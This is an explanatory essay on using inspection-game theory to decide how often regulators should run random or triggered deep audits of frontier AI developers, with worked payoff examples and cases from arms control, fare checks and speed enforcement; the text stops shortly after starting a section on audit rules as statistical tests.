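# Random and Triggered Deep Audits of AI Developers: What Inspection Games Predict

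## The audit problem and the parts of an inspection game

An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector who decides when to inspect and an inspected party who decides whether to break a rule, each anticipating the other. Mathematicians first built these models in the early 1960s for arms control. Later applications include tax auditing, fare evasion, environmental pollution and homeland security (von Stengel, 2016, *Recursive Inspection Games*).

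Regulators of artificial intelligence now face a problem with the same structure. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have obligations to the public that outsiders cannot easily check, such as running the safety tests they describe and reporting incidents in full. A routine check is a fixed, cheap test or report required of every developer, and it catches some failures. A deep audit is a costly investigation with wide access to models, records and staff. It catches more failures, but no inspector can afford many of them. The European Union's evaluation unit had 36 people a few days before its powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

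An inspector that can do only a few deep audits can choose developers by lottery, which gives every developer the same chance of an audit whatever it does. But if most developers comply, most of these audits will go to firms with no violations to find. The inspector can instead follow triggers, which are warning signs, from routine checks or other sources such as a whistleblower, that raise the chance of a deep audit. Triggers direct audits to where violations are more likely, provided that the signs really do go with violations and developers cannot suppress them. A developer that knows which signs matter can try to suppress them, which is known as masking, and if the inspector audits only on triggers, a developer that shows no signs will not be audited. Both methods draw on the same limited number of audits, so each audit reserved for the lottery leaves one fewer for following up warning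 signs.

Laws are only now beginning to require audits of these companies. An Illinois law will require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an independent third party for an annual compliance audit from January 1, 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and to evaluate a model if the answers fall short (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, 2026). In late November 2026, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). At that time, the audit bills before the US Congress had not become law, and one of them could bar new state auditing duties (Broadband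 Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

The Illinois audit works more like a routine check than a deep audit, at least in how cases are chosen, because every covered developer undergoes it every year. The Commission's power is closer to a triggered deep audit. An unsatisfactory reply is the trigger, and the Commission decides whether to act on it.

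### Dresher's sampling problem

The problem of choosing whom to inspect when inspections are few is about six decades older than its AI version. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, studied it in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962). He worried that the inspected side might tamper with the population from which the inspector draws a sample, to make detection less likely. He considered agreements limiting military production, where the inspector would examine items from an assembly line, and a nuclear test ban, where the inspector would examine seismic events, any of which could be an earthquake or a concealed explosion.

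In both cases Dresher allowed the inspector a fixed number of inspections for a set period or series of events. He used the number of inspections and the size of the population to derive the best way of sampling, solving the game recursively, one stage at a time. The seismic case has elements of both random and triggered inspection. A tremor is a warning sign, though a poor one, and because tremors outnumber inspections, the inspector still has to decide which to visit.

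Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, think Dresher's was probably the first genuine inspection game in the open literature. They also distinguish such games from quality control, which can look very similar on paper. A factory tester samples a batch of parts to estimate how many are faulty, and the parts do not respond to the sampling plan. A treaty violator, however, will cheat where and when the plan is weakest, so the inspector has to choose a plan that holds up even when the violator anticipates it.

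*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) divides the work that followed into three phases. From about 1961 to 1968, studies of a nuclear test ban focused more on game theory than on measurement error. From 1968 to about 1985, work centred on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. Its inspectors relied on material accountancy, the comparison of recorded and measured stocks of nuclear material, so modellers had to add statistical decision theory. From 1985 on, new problems arose from far-reaching agreements on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and chemical weapons, and from the perceived failures of the non-proliferation system in Iraq and North Korea, and researchers turned to the boundary between the technical and political sides of verification.

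### Players, payoffs and best responses

The simplest inspection game has two players: an inspector, who chooses whether to carry out a deep audit, and a developer, who chooses whether to violate a rule. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own. Each combination of choices gives each player a payoff, a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player.

The following payoffs are in arbitrary units. They are an illustration, not an estimate for any real company or regulator.

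- A violation gains the developer 10, and the developer keeps this gain whatever happens afterwards.
- If an audit finds the violation, the developer loses 40.
- A deep audit finds a violation, where there is one, with probability 0.8.
- An audit costs the inspector 2.
- Catching a violation is worth 20 to the inspector.

Even on-site inspectors normally have a detection probability below 1. Avenhaus and Krieger consider a store for spent nuclear fuel with 100 sealed casks, where a thief would have to break one seal to get enough plutonium for a weapon. The chance of finding that seal equals the share of seals that the inspector checks. Each check takes about five minutes, and a one-day visit leaves two to three hours to check seals. The inspector can therefore check 24 to 36 seals, which gives a 24% to 36% chance of detection. An audit of an AI developer has no such simple formula, but the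 auditor will also read only some of the records and interview only some of the staff.

Multiplying out the illustrative numbers gives the average payoffs for each combination of choices:

| | Developer complies | Developer violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector audits | Developer 0, inspector −2 | Developer 10 − 0.8 × 40 = −22, inspector 0.8 × 20 − 2 = 14 |
| Inspector does not audit | Developer 0, inspector 0 | Developer 10, inspector 0 |

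The inspector's payoffs in the right-hand column leave out the harm that a violation does to the public. This makes the inspector appear to gain from violations, since catching one brings in 14 and a compliant developer brings in nothing. If the harm were subtracted from the inspector's payoff in both right-hand cells, auditing would still be better than not auditing by 14, so the harm does not affect whether to audit a developer that is violating. It matters a good deal when comparing outcomes with and without violations.

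A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff against a given choice by the other player. Here the best responses form a cycle. If the developer complies, the inspector does better to save the 2 by not auditing. If the inspector does not audit, the developer does better to violate. If the developer violates, the inspector does better to audit, and if the inspector is sure to audit, the developer does better to comply.

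A Nash equilibrium is a pair of plans, one for each player, such that neither player could do better by changing only its own plan. None of the four cells in the table is an equilibrium, because in each cell one player would do better by switching. An equilibrium exists only if the players may use mixed strategies, in which a player chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. Von Stengel gives the same explanation for randomness in his much more elaborate game. The inspector prefers to inspect only when there is a violation, and the inspected party prefers to violate only when there is no inspection, so each side could exploit any fixed pattern in the other's behaviour.

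### The deterrence threshold

How likely must an audit be before violating stops paying? Write *a* for the probability that a developer which violates will face a deep audit. A violation then has an expected payoff of

10 − *a* × 0.8 × 40 = 10 − 32*a*,

while compliance pays 0. The two are equal when

*a* = 10 / (0.8 × 40) = 0.3125.

This value, 31.25%, is the deterrence threshold, the lowest probability of a deep audit, given a violation, at which violating no longer benefits the developer. Exactly at the threshold the developer is indifferent, so in practice the inspector would want a slightly higher probability. In general, the threshold is the gain from a violation divided by the product of the detection probability and the penalty. Only the ratio of gain to penalty matters, so both can be measured in any common unit. Avenhaus and Krieger reach a similar conclusion for their inspection-timing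 games, where the inspector needs to know the ratio of the operator's gain to its loss but neither figure separately.

The threshold is quite sensitive to its inputs. If the gain doubles to 20, or the detection probability halves to 0.4, the threshold rises to 62.5%. If the penalty falls from 40 to 12.5, it reaches 100%, and for any smaller penalty no frequency of auditing deters the developer. These figures assume that the developer keeps the gain even when caught. If it forfeited the original gain of 10 on detection, it would lose 50 in all, and the threshold would drop to 25%.

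That upper limit matters at actual penalty levels. Latham & Watkins put the maximum civil penalty under the Illinois law at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If the fine were the only consequence of detection and audits found 80% of violations, a developer would profit from a first violation worth more than $800,000 even if an audit were certain. That is a small sum for the companies the audit duty covers, which all have revenues above $500 million. The European maximum is much higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives it as 3% of global turnover or €15 million, and for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 3% is €300 million. Detection can also drive away customers, lead to lawsuits and damage a developer's reputation, so the fine understates the penalty that belongs in the formula, probably by a lot. But those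 other losses are hard to measure, and a regulator that guesses at them may guess too high and audit too rarely.

Developers also differ in how much they gain from skipping a test. A company a few weeks behind a rival may gain much more than one with a comfortable lead, so an audit rate that deters the second company may not deter the first. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear facilities, had this problem when its administrators tried to apply a single technical measure, the probability of detection, to states with different incentives. Avenhaus and Krieger, who side with the critics of this approach, report that the statistician Carl Bennett thought the administrators were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem".

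### Triggers, firing rates and commitment

The threshold applies to the chance of an audit *given a violation*. Under a pure lottery, compliant developers face the same chance, so deterrence requires many audits. With 16 developers, a 31.25% lottery means five deep audits per round. If the inspector can carry out only two, the chance falls to 12.5%, and a violation still has an expected payoff of 10 − 32 × 0.125 = 6.

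A trigger can make the chance of an audit differ between compliant and violating developers. Its firing rate is the probability that it goes off, which is defined separately for each group. For compliant developers it is the false-alarm rate, and for violating developers it is one minus the rate of missed violations. If the two firing rates are equal, the trigger selects violators no better than a lottery would. The further the rate for violators exceeds the rate for compliant developers, the more of a small audit budget goes to violators. With a given test, however, the two rates move together, so an inspector cannot simply demand a low rate for compliant developers and a high one for violators. Avenhaus and Krieger note that pushing the false-alarm rate towards zero generally pushes the rate of missed violations towards one.

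False alarms also burden the developer, which has to open its records and give up staff time. The table above leaves out this burden. Under a lottery, the omission does not affect the comparison between complying and violating, because compliant and violating developers bear the burden equally often. If a trigger fires more often for violators, they bear the burden more often, so even an audit that finds nothing adds a little to deterrence.

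The remaining part of the game is commitment, the inspector's ability to announce a rule for choosing audits and be bound by it. Suppose the inspector announces an audit probability just above 31.25%, and the developer believes it and complies. Each audit then lowers the inspector's payoff by 2 and finds nothing, so the inspector is tempted to skip the next one. A developer that foresees this will not believe the announcement unless a statute, a fixed budget or a public lottery binds the inspector to it. The inspector has to announce the probability but can keep the realized schedule, meaning the actual dates or cases drawn, secret.

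Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call commitment "leadership" because the inspector moves first by announcing its strategy and the other side responds. Commitment can change behaviour even when the inspection plan stays the same. In von Stengel's game, which follows Michael Maschler's earlier work on commitment, the inspector commits to the same random plan it would have used without an announcement. The inspected party, which would otherwise violate some of the time, then complies while inspections remain, and the inspector ends up better off.

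## Theory: how often to audit at random, with and without an announced rate

### Choosing without seeing the other side's choice

When an inspector has no warning signs and announces nothing, it decides whether to audit and the developer decides whether to violate, without either seeing the other's decision. Their best responses form a cycle, so the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning strategies that always pick the same action. The equilibrium instead consists of two probabilities, one that the inspector audits and one that the developer violates.

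The deterrence threshold supplies the inspector's probability. Violating and complying pay the developer the same when the inspector audits 31.25% of the time. For the other probability, write *v* for the chance that the developer violates. An audit gains the inspector 14 if the developer has violated and loses 2 if it has not, so its expected payoff is

14*v* − 2(1 − *v*) = 16*v* − 2,

while not auditing pays 0. The two are equal when

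*v* = 2 / (0.8 × 20) = 0.125.

In equilibrium, the inspector audits 31.25% of the time and the developer violates 12.5% of the time. If the inspector audited more often, the developer would never violate and the extra audits would be wasted. If it audited less often, the developer would always violate and the inspector would want to audit every time. With 16 such developers, an average round has five audits and two violations. Each violator has a 0.3125 × 0.8 = 25% chance of detection, so the inspector finds an average of one violation every two rounds.

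Each player's probability depends on the *other* player's payoffs. The developer's gain from a violation and penalty if caught determine the audit rate, while the inspector's cost of auditing and reward for a catch determine the violation rate. Both rates also depend on how well an audit detects violations.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, solves a version of this game for ticket checks on public transport in Munich. In equilibrium, the operator checks a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine, and the share who travel without a ticket equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. If the fare were €3, the fine €60 and the cost of a check €0.60 (all invented figures), the operator would check 5% of passengers and 1% would travel without a ticket.

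Avenhaus reports that Munich's actual figures roughly fitted the formula for the checking rate. In equilibrium the fines should also just cover the cost of the checks, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus thinks one reason is that habitual fare dodgers often recognise the inspectors in time, so the checks are not purely random. A developer that hears of an audit early enough to tidy its records would have the same advantage.

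### The paradox of penalties

Suppose a legislature doubles the penalty from 40 to 80. The equilibrium audit rate halves to 10 / (0.8 × 80) = 15.625%, but the violation rate stays at 12.5% because the penalty does not appear in its formula. The table shows the effects of changing one number in the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Audit rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.25% | 12.5% |
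| Penalty doubles to 80 | 15.625% | 12.5% |
| Gain from violating doubles to 20 | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Cost of an audit halves to 1 | 31.25% | 6.25% |
| Inspector's reward for a catch doubles to 40 | 31.25% | 6.25% |
| Detection probability rises to 1 | 25% | 10% |

This result is sometimes called the paradox of penalties, and its best-known advocate is the political scientist George Tsebelis. In *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) accused economists of the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", meaning that they treated a thinking opponent as if it were part of nature, like the weather. On his account, a heavier fine reduces speeding in the short run, but the police then find fewer speeders and cut their patrols, drivers notice, and speeding returns to its old rate. He applied the same reasoning to regulated firms and concluded that a government that wants fewer violations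 has to change the monitoring agency's payoffs. In the table, that means cheaper audits or a larger reward for catching violations.

There are several reasons not to base policy directly on this equilibrium. One is that the paradox appears only when the penalty is large enough that an audit could deter the developer. In the example, the developer always violates if the penalty is below 12.5, so raising it from 10 to 40 cuts violations from 100% to 12.5%. The fines in the Illinois law may well be too small on their own to deter developers, and raising them could cut violations substantially.

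The paradox also holds only if the inspector gains nothing from a heavier penalty. In Avenhaus's Munich model, the operator keeps the fines, so a larger fine makes each check more profitable. Doubling the fine halves both the checking rate and fare dodging. An AI regulator probably would not keep the fines, but it might get more credit for uncovering a violation that leads to a €300 million penalty than for one that leads to a warning.

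Another objection is that companies do not decide at random whether to run their safety tests. Each side in a mixed equilibrium is also indifferent between its actions, so it has no reason to choose the exact probabilities that keep the other side indifferent. The usual reply is that the randomness can come from differences between players that others cannot see. Suppose many developers have different, private gains from violating, and the inspector is indifferent about auditing when one in eight violates. The audit rate then settles where only the eighth with the largest gains violate. If the penalty doubles, the audit rate halves and the same eighth violate, so the paradox that higher penalties do not reduce violations holds even though nobody randomises. *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis 1993) reports that a model with incomplete information on both sides gives the same result as Tsebelis's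 original game.

Real developers also have more than two options. Tsebelis extends his argument to games with many kinds of violation and many ways of dividing enforcement. He claims that any two-player game without a pure equilibrium has exactly one mixed equilibrium, which is too strong because larger games can have several. He also allows for an exception to his argument, since a change in payoffs may alter which actions a player mixes. If a heavier penalty for concealing a dangerous test result led developers to commit only minor reporting violations, the public would be better off even if the number of violations stayed the same.

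It is less clear how players would reach the equilibrium. Tsebelis argues that they need not be very rational, because players who switch to whatever has worked better so far will end up there. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies nearly the same game between two AI models, one that solves problems and one that decides whether to audit the answers. It derives the same kind of equilibrium, in which stronger penalties reduce auditing, but finds that this equilibrium is not in general stable for models that adjust gradually. The violation and audit rates may instead keep circling around it. If regulators and companies also adjust slowly, a heavier penalty could reduce violations for years before the inspector cut back on audits, and those years may matter most in a field that changes as fast as AI.

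Tsebelis offered little empirical support in 1989. He cited a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found the evidence insufficient to confirm that penalties deter crime. That finding is consistent with penalties having no effect, but also with their having an effect that the data were too poor to reveal. Experimenters have since tested the paradox in the laboratory. His broader complaint about ignoring the other side's response has held up better. Weissing and Ostrom (1991), in *Crime and Punishment*, judged that it had "weathered the storm of commentaries" on his work.

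Perhaps the most important assumption is that the inspector can lower its audit rate whenever violations become rarer. If the rate is fixed, the inspector can't respond to a higher penalty by auditing less, as it does in Tsebelis's argument. With a fixed rate of 20%, the expected payoff from a violation is 10 − 0.2 × 0.8 × 40 = 3.6 under the original penalty and −2.8 under the doubled one, so doubling the penalty changes the developer's best choice from always violating to never violating.

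### Announcing the rate first

The inspector can instead set the rate and commit to it in advance, as Michael Maschler proposed in 1966. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, call this the "inspector-leadership principle" and note that, under reasonable assumptions, it implies that the inspected party will behave legally.

In the example, a binding announcement of an audit rate just above 31.25% leads the developer to comply. The inspector audits about as often as in the game without an announcement, but violations fall from 12.5% to zero. Without commitment, full compliance cannot last because the inspector would stop auditing if all developers complied. A binding announcement keeps the audits going, so the developer has no reason to stop complying.

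Whether the inspector prefers this outcome depends on how much it cares about the harm from violations. Suppose each violation does 50 in harm to the public. Without an announcement, the expected harm is 0.125 × 50 = 6.25 per developer, and the inspector's costs and rewards from auditing cancel out. With an announcement, there is no harm, and the audits cost 0.3125 × 2 = 0.625 per developer, a tenth as much. Commitment is worthwhile when the harm per violation exceeds 5. Below 5, the inspector would do better to announce a rate just under the threshold and collect its reward for catching violators. An agency whose reputation rests on the number of cases it brings may face a similar incentive even when the real harm is large.

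At exactly 31.25% the developer is indifferent between complying and violating, so assuming that it complies may seem arbitrary. Avenhaus addresses the same problem in an arms-control model where the inspector announces how sensitive its test will be. A more sensitive test misses fewer violations but raises more false alarms. In the equilibrium the state complies even though it is indifferent. If it did not, the inspector could get it to comply by making the test very slightly more sensitive, so the indifference has little practical importance.

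Commitment also changes what a heavier penalty achieves. If the penalty doubles, an inspector that can commit can announce an audit rate just above 15.625%, which cuts the cost of auditing by about half and keeps violations at zero. In Tsebelis's game, doubling the penalty brings the same saving, but an eighth of developers continue to violate.

### Keeping the promise

Once everyone complies, however, the inspector is tempted to stop auditing. With 16 developers, a rate of 31.25% means five audits per round that cost 10 in total and find nothing, and a new director or a finance ministry could reasonably ask why the agency keeps doing them. If developers expect the audits to lapse, both sides return to the equilibrium they would reach without commitment. Tsebelis briefly considers the case where one side moves first and says that the same equilibrium results. But in his argument the police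 cut enforcement once the public obeys, which a binding commitment would prevent.

One way to bind the inspector is to fix its budget. If a legislature gives the agency money that it can spend only on five deep audits, skipping an audit saves the agency nothing. The inspector's cost of an audit in the formula for the violation rate is then close to zero, and so is the violation rate. The money must be secure for several years, though, since a legislature can also be tempted to cut the budget of an agency that finds no violations.

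Traffic police in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders had an arrangement of this kind, described in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010). At the start of each year, the police received a budget that determined how many speeding tickets they could issue. Officers planned radar checks at least a month ahead and appear to have always carried them out. Because the budget limited tickets rather than checks, it bound the police less tightly than a budget for a set number of audits would bind an AI regulator.

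Outsiders cannot easily tell whether an inspector is keeping to an announced audit probability. If the announced rate implies five audits a year and only two take place, the shortfall might be due to chance or to a broken promise. A public draw can address this problem. The inspector could announce the exact number of audits, publish a numbered list of developers, and select from it using a number it does not control, such as the result of a state lottery on a date set in advance. Anyone could then repeat the calculation and check that the selected developers were audited.

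The result of the draw has to stay secret until developers can no longer change their conduct in response. If they learn in January who will be audited for the coming year, the companies on the list will comply and the others can violate freely. A January draw for the previous year's conduct avoids this, provided the law requires developers to keep their records in the meantime. For surprise visits during the year, the inspector could make the draw under seal in front of an outside witness and publish the result afterwards.

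Neither device ensures thorough audits. An agency that has to carry out five audits can still put less effort into each one. If that halves the detection probability, the threshold doubles, and a lottery that selects 31.25% of developers no longer deters any of them. A credible promise therefore needs to cover the scope of an audit as well as its frequency, for example by setting a minimum number of staff interviews and listing the records the auditor must read.

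### When the budget is too small

Suppose there are 100 developers and the inspector can afford only 20 audits. Under a uniform lottery each developer faces a 20% chance of an audit, a violation still pays 3.6, and all 100 violate. The inspector could instead announce that 64 named developers face a rate of 31.25% and the other 36 face none. This also takes 64 × 0.3125 = 20 audits, but it deters the 64. (In practice the rate would have to be slightly higher and the group slightly smaller.)

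The economist Edward Lazear made this argument using police on a road. In *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), an earlier version of the work, he supposes that each officer can watch one mile. If there are so few officers that drivers would speed everywhere when police locations are secret, announcing the locations is better because it at least stops speeding there. If there are enough officers to deter speeding everywhere, secrecy is better because an announcement would free drivers to speed on all the unwatched miles. His real example is the California Highway Patrol, which announced on television that it was targeting 250 miles of Interstate 80 for drunk-driving checks over the July 4 weekend in 2004. The published version, *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear 2006), concludes that incentives should be concentrated on those for whom the desired action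 is burdensome. Among AI developers, these are likely to be the companies in the closest races.

Audits can also be too concentrated. Guaranteeing audits for 20 developers would deter only those 20, because each would be audited far more than is needed to deter it. Eeckhout and colleagues criticise Lazear for a related restriction in his scheme, which leaves the less-watched group with no checks. They show that an inspector minimising violations never needs more than two groups, but that the group with the lower rate should often face some checks. The next table illustrates this. In its last column, half the developers gain 4 from violating, so an audit rate of 12.5% is enough to deter them, and the other half gain 10. The inspector cannot tell the two types apart.

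| Use of 20 audits among 100 developers | Violators if all gain 10 | Violators if half gain 4 and half gain 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% for everyone | 100 | 50 |
| 100% for 20, none for 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 31.25% for 64, none for 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 31.25% for 40, 12.5% for 60 | 60 | 30 |

When gains differ, the best of these schemes gives every developer some chance of an audit and gives 40 of them, chosen at random, a higher chance. Sometimes equal treatment is best. If every developer gained 5, for example, the threshold would be 15.625% and a uniform 20% lottery would deter all 100. In general, Eeckhout and colleagues find that splitting a population helps when the violation rate falls slowly at first and then faster as checks become more frequent. If each extra check deters fewer people than the last, the inspector should treat everyone alike.

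Belgian police announced that they would run radar checks on one section of a motorway within a six-hour period, and hid the machine. On the two main motorways, a driver's chance of a check was about 20% to 24% on announced sections and 1% to 2% elsewhere. Eeckhout and colleagues estimate that an announcement reduced the share of drivers speeding by between 2% and 19%, depending on the road and the statistical model. So most speeders kept speeding even though their chance of detection was more than ten times higher, unlike the identical developers in the example, whose response is all-or-nothing.

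The theory also implies that an inspector with a larger budget should extend the higher rate to more people without raising it. With 25 audits instead of 20, the inspector in the first example would cover 80 developers at the same 31.25%. In Belgium, the number of tickets the police could issue more than doubled between 2000 and 2002, and the number of announced checks rose from 66 to 337, while the chance of a check on an announced section stayed at roughly a quarter. This fits the prediction but is not very decisive evidence for it. The chance was about a quarter because police ran the radar for about three of the six hours in one of two directions, and they might have kept that routine for other reasons.

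An AI regulator would find a split audit rate harder to defend than a uniform one. Under the scheme with 64 developers, every audit goes to a company that complies, while the regulator can be fairly sure that the other 36 are violating. The regulator would therefore be even more tempted than before to move audits to those 36, which would destroy the deterrence. The scheme would also look like a failure to anyone who judged it by the number of violations found. The uniform lottery finds 16 on average and the split scheme finds none, even though 64 fewer developers violate under the split scheme. Lazear notes a similar conflict in tax enforcement, where keeping audit rules secret can bring in more money while deterring no one.

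The split also depends on knowing the threshold. If violating were worth 11 instead of 10, the threshold would be 34.4%, and all 64 developers would go back to violating. Announcing 40% for 50 developers leaves some margin for this error, but 14 fewer companies comply. The split also depends on developers being unable to move into the less-watched group. Eeckhout and colleagues use the example of eye colour, which people cannot easily change, but a company might be able to shift risky work to a subsidiary outside the audited group.

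Rudolf Avenhaus and Marc Kilgour studied in 2004 when arms-control inspectors should spread their effort and when they should concentrate it. AI inspectors also face this choice when deciding how long each audit should be. In the example, 20 full audits can deter 64 developers, but an inspector could do 40 half-length audits instead. If a half-length audit finds 60% of violations, because inspectors check the most useful records first, 40 of them can deter 96 developers. If it finds only 30%, because most violations come to light only after long cross-checking, they can deter just 48. Regulators do not yet have good estimates of these detection rates, and measuring them could be more valuable than a modest increase in the number of audits.

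### Rare audits and large penalties

The other way to stretch a small budget is to raise the penalty. The economist Gary Becker laid the basis for this in 1968 with what Agarwal and colleagues call the "Rational Offender" hypothesis, that people weigh the gain from an offence against the chance of detection and the severity of the punishment. If only the product of chance and severity matters, a government can get the same deterrence from frequent audits with small penalties or rare audits with large ones. Rare audits with large penalties are cheaper, because audits use staff and time while a fine mostly moves money between parties. In the example, a penalty of 400 lowers the threshold to 3.125%, which with 16 developers is one audit every two rounds instead of five per round.

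Tsebelis criticized this reasoning, but he and Becker can both be right about different inspectors. Becker's conclusion holds if the government can set an audit rate and keep to it, while Tsebelis's holds if the inspector is free to respond to falling violations.

Even with a firm commitment, the law usually caps the penalty. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the European maximum of 3% of turnover is €300 million, so a 3.125% audit rate with 80% detection would deter only violations worth less than €7.5 million. A 31.25% rate would deter those worth less than €75 million. A company also cannot lose more than it has. A start-up with assets of 50, in the units of the example, treats a penalty of 400 as a penalty of 50, so deterring it takes an audit rate of 25%.

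Large penalties also make mistakes more serious. Suppose that 2% of audits of compliant developers wrongly report a violation. Making penalties ten times larger and audits a tenth as frequent leaves the average loss from these errors unchanged, but one company now bears the loss that ten would have shared. Courts are likely to demand stronger proof before approving such a large penalty, so fewer real violations would lead to one. And if every violation carries the maximum penalty, a developer that has already filed an incomplete incident report has little to lose by falsifying its test results.

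Very rare audits also make it harder to see whether the inspector is keeping its promise. If each of 16 developers had an independent 3.125% chance of being audited in each round, about 60% of rounds would have no audits. Without a public draw, developers would need to see many rounds without an audit before they could tell an honest inspector from one that had stopped auditing.

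## Theory: deep audits set off by a warning sign the developer cannot influence

Under a lottery at the deterrence threshold, the inspector audits 31.25% of compliant developers and finds no violations among them. A good trigger can deter violations equally well with far fewer audits. Suppose a warning sign, such as a complaint from a former employee or a mismatch between a developer's test report and what its customers observe, appears for 50% of developers that violate and 5% of those that comply. Both rates are invented, like the payoffs. The developer knows the rates but can affect whether the sign appears only by complying. This assumption would fail if the developer could mask the sign.

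### Which cases to audit first

The inspector now chooses two numbers: *t*, the probability of an audit after a trigger, and *r*, the baseline random rate. The chance of a deep audit is then

- 0.5*t* + 0.5*r* for a violating developer, and
- 0.05*t* + 0.95*r* for a compliant one.

The inspector wants to keep the violator's chance of an audit at 31.25% while making the compliant developer's chance as small as possible. Raising *t* by one percentage point adds 0.5 points to the violator's chance and 0.05 points to the compliant developer's. Raising *r* by one point also adds 0.5 points for the violator, but it adds 0.95 points for the compliant developer. Random audits therefore produce 19 times as many wasted audits for the same gain in deterrence, so the inspector should not use them for deterrence until it is auditing every triggered case.

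In this example, audits of triggered cases are enough to deter, so *r* stays at zero. Then 0.5*t* = 0.3125 gives *t* = 62.5%, and the inspector audits 0.05 × 62.5% = 3.1% of compliant developers. With 16 compliant developers, that is one deep audit every two rounds instead of five per round. This tenfold reduction occurs because the trigger is ten times as likely to go off for a violator as for a compliant developer. As long as audits of triggered cases are enough to deter, the reduction equals this ratio of firing rates, whatever the gain from violating or the penalty.

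### Without a binding announcement

The trigger also helps an inspector that cannot commit to a rule. Write *v* again for the chance that a developer violates. After a trigger, the chance that the developer has violated is

0.5*v* / (0.5*v* + 0.05(1 − *v*)).

An audit is worthwhile when this chance is at least 12.5%, as in the game without a trigger. Setting the expression equal to 12.5% gives *v* = 1/71, or about 1.4%, compared with 12.5% without the trigger. In terms of odds, 12.5% is 1 to 7. The trigger multiplies the odds of a violation by ten, so odds of 1 to 70 beforehand are enough to justify an audit.

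In this equilibrium, the inspector audits 62.5% of developers with a trigger and no others, because a developer without a trigger has only a 0.7% chance of having violated. A violator's chance of being audited is still 31.25%. Violations become rarer because the inspector remains willing to audit even when few developers violate.

Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2002), in *Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security*, derived this kind of equilibrium for companies that use software to detect intruders on their networks. When the software raises an alarm, staff decide whether to search the logs by hand, which is slow and does not always find the intruder.

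A good trigger makes commitment less valuable, though still worth having. If each violation does 50 in harm, the trigger cuts expected harm without commitment from 6.25 to 0.70 per developer. With the trigger and a binding announcement, no developer violates, and the audits cost 0.06 per developer. Commitment saves about 0.64 per developer with the trigger and 5.6 without it.

Keeping the promise to audit is still hard, because once all developers comply, every trigger is a false alarm. Dionne, Giuliano and Picard (2009), in *Optimal Auditing with Scoring*, find the same tension in insurance fraud. When there are many possible warning signs, the insurer's best rule includes some investigations that are expected to cost more than they recover, because they deter other customers from cheating. Dionne and his colleagues conclude that an insurer should not run its investigation unit as a profit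 centre.

### A trigger that reaches too few violators

Now suppose the trigger goes off for only 20% of violators and 2% of compliant developers. The ratio is still ten, but auditing every triggered case gives a violator only a 20% chance of an audit, which is below the threshold. The inspector has to add random audits of developers with no trigger until

0.2 + 0.8*r* = 0.3125,

which gives a baseline random rate of 14.1%. It then audits 0.02 + 0.98 × 14.1% = 15.8% of compliant developers. This is half as many as under the lottery, but five times as many as with the stronger trigger.

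The next table compares several triggers. The first three percentage columns describe the cheapest rule that deters violations when the inspector can commit, and the last gives the violation rate when the inspector cannot.

| Firing rates (violating / compliant) | Audit probability after a trigger | Baseline random rate | Compliant developers audited | Violation rate without commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
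| No trigger | – | 31.25% | 31.25% | 12.5% |
| 50% / 5% | 62.5% | 0% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| 50% / 2.5% | 62.5% | 0% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| 20% / 2% | 100% | 14.1% | 15.8% | 14.9% |
| 20% / 0% | 100% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 15.2% |

Halving false alarms halves wasted audits when the trigger flags half of violators. When it flags only a fifth, even eliminating false alarms barely helps, because most wasted audits come from the random draw. An inspector with a weak trigger should therefore look for signs that flag more violators before trying to make the existing ones more precise.

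The last column shows that, without commitment, the weak trigger raises the violation rate above the 12.5% that would occur with no trigger. When the trigger does not fire, the inspector becomes more confident that the developer has complied, and so less willing to audit. Violations then have to become more common before random audits are worth their cost again. If each violation causes 50 in harm, the expected harm per developer rises from 6.25 to 7.45, and the extra catches recover only about 0.4 of this.

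Cavusoglu and colleagues found the same effect and concluded that some companies would be better off without the software. They assumed an alarm that catches at least half of intruders, but their formula also gives the 14.9% in the audit example. According to the later journal version, *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture*, detection software benefits a company only if its detection rate exceeds a critical value, which depends on the hacker's gains and costs. In the audit example that value is the deterrence threshold, 31.25%. A regulator that can commit to random audits benefits from even the weak trigger, but one that cannot could end up with more violations if it sets up a whistleblower line and few violators have a whistleblower.

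### The audit rule as a statistical test

In their 2002 survey, Avenhaus and colleagues present the general inspection problem as a statistical hypothesis test, extended to data that the inspected party can manipulate. The inspector observes the data and decides between two hypotheses, legal and illegal behaviour.

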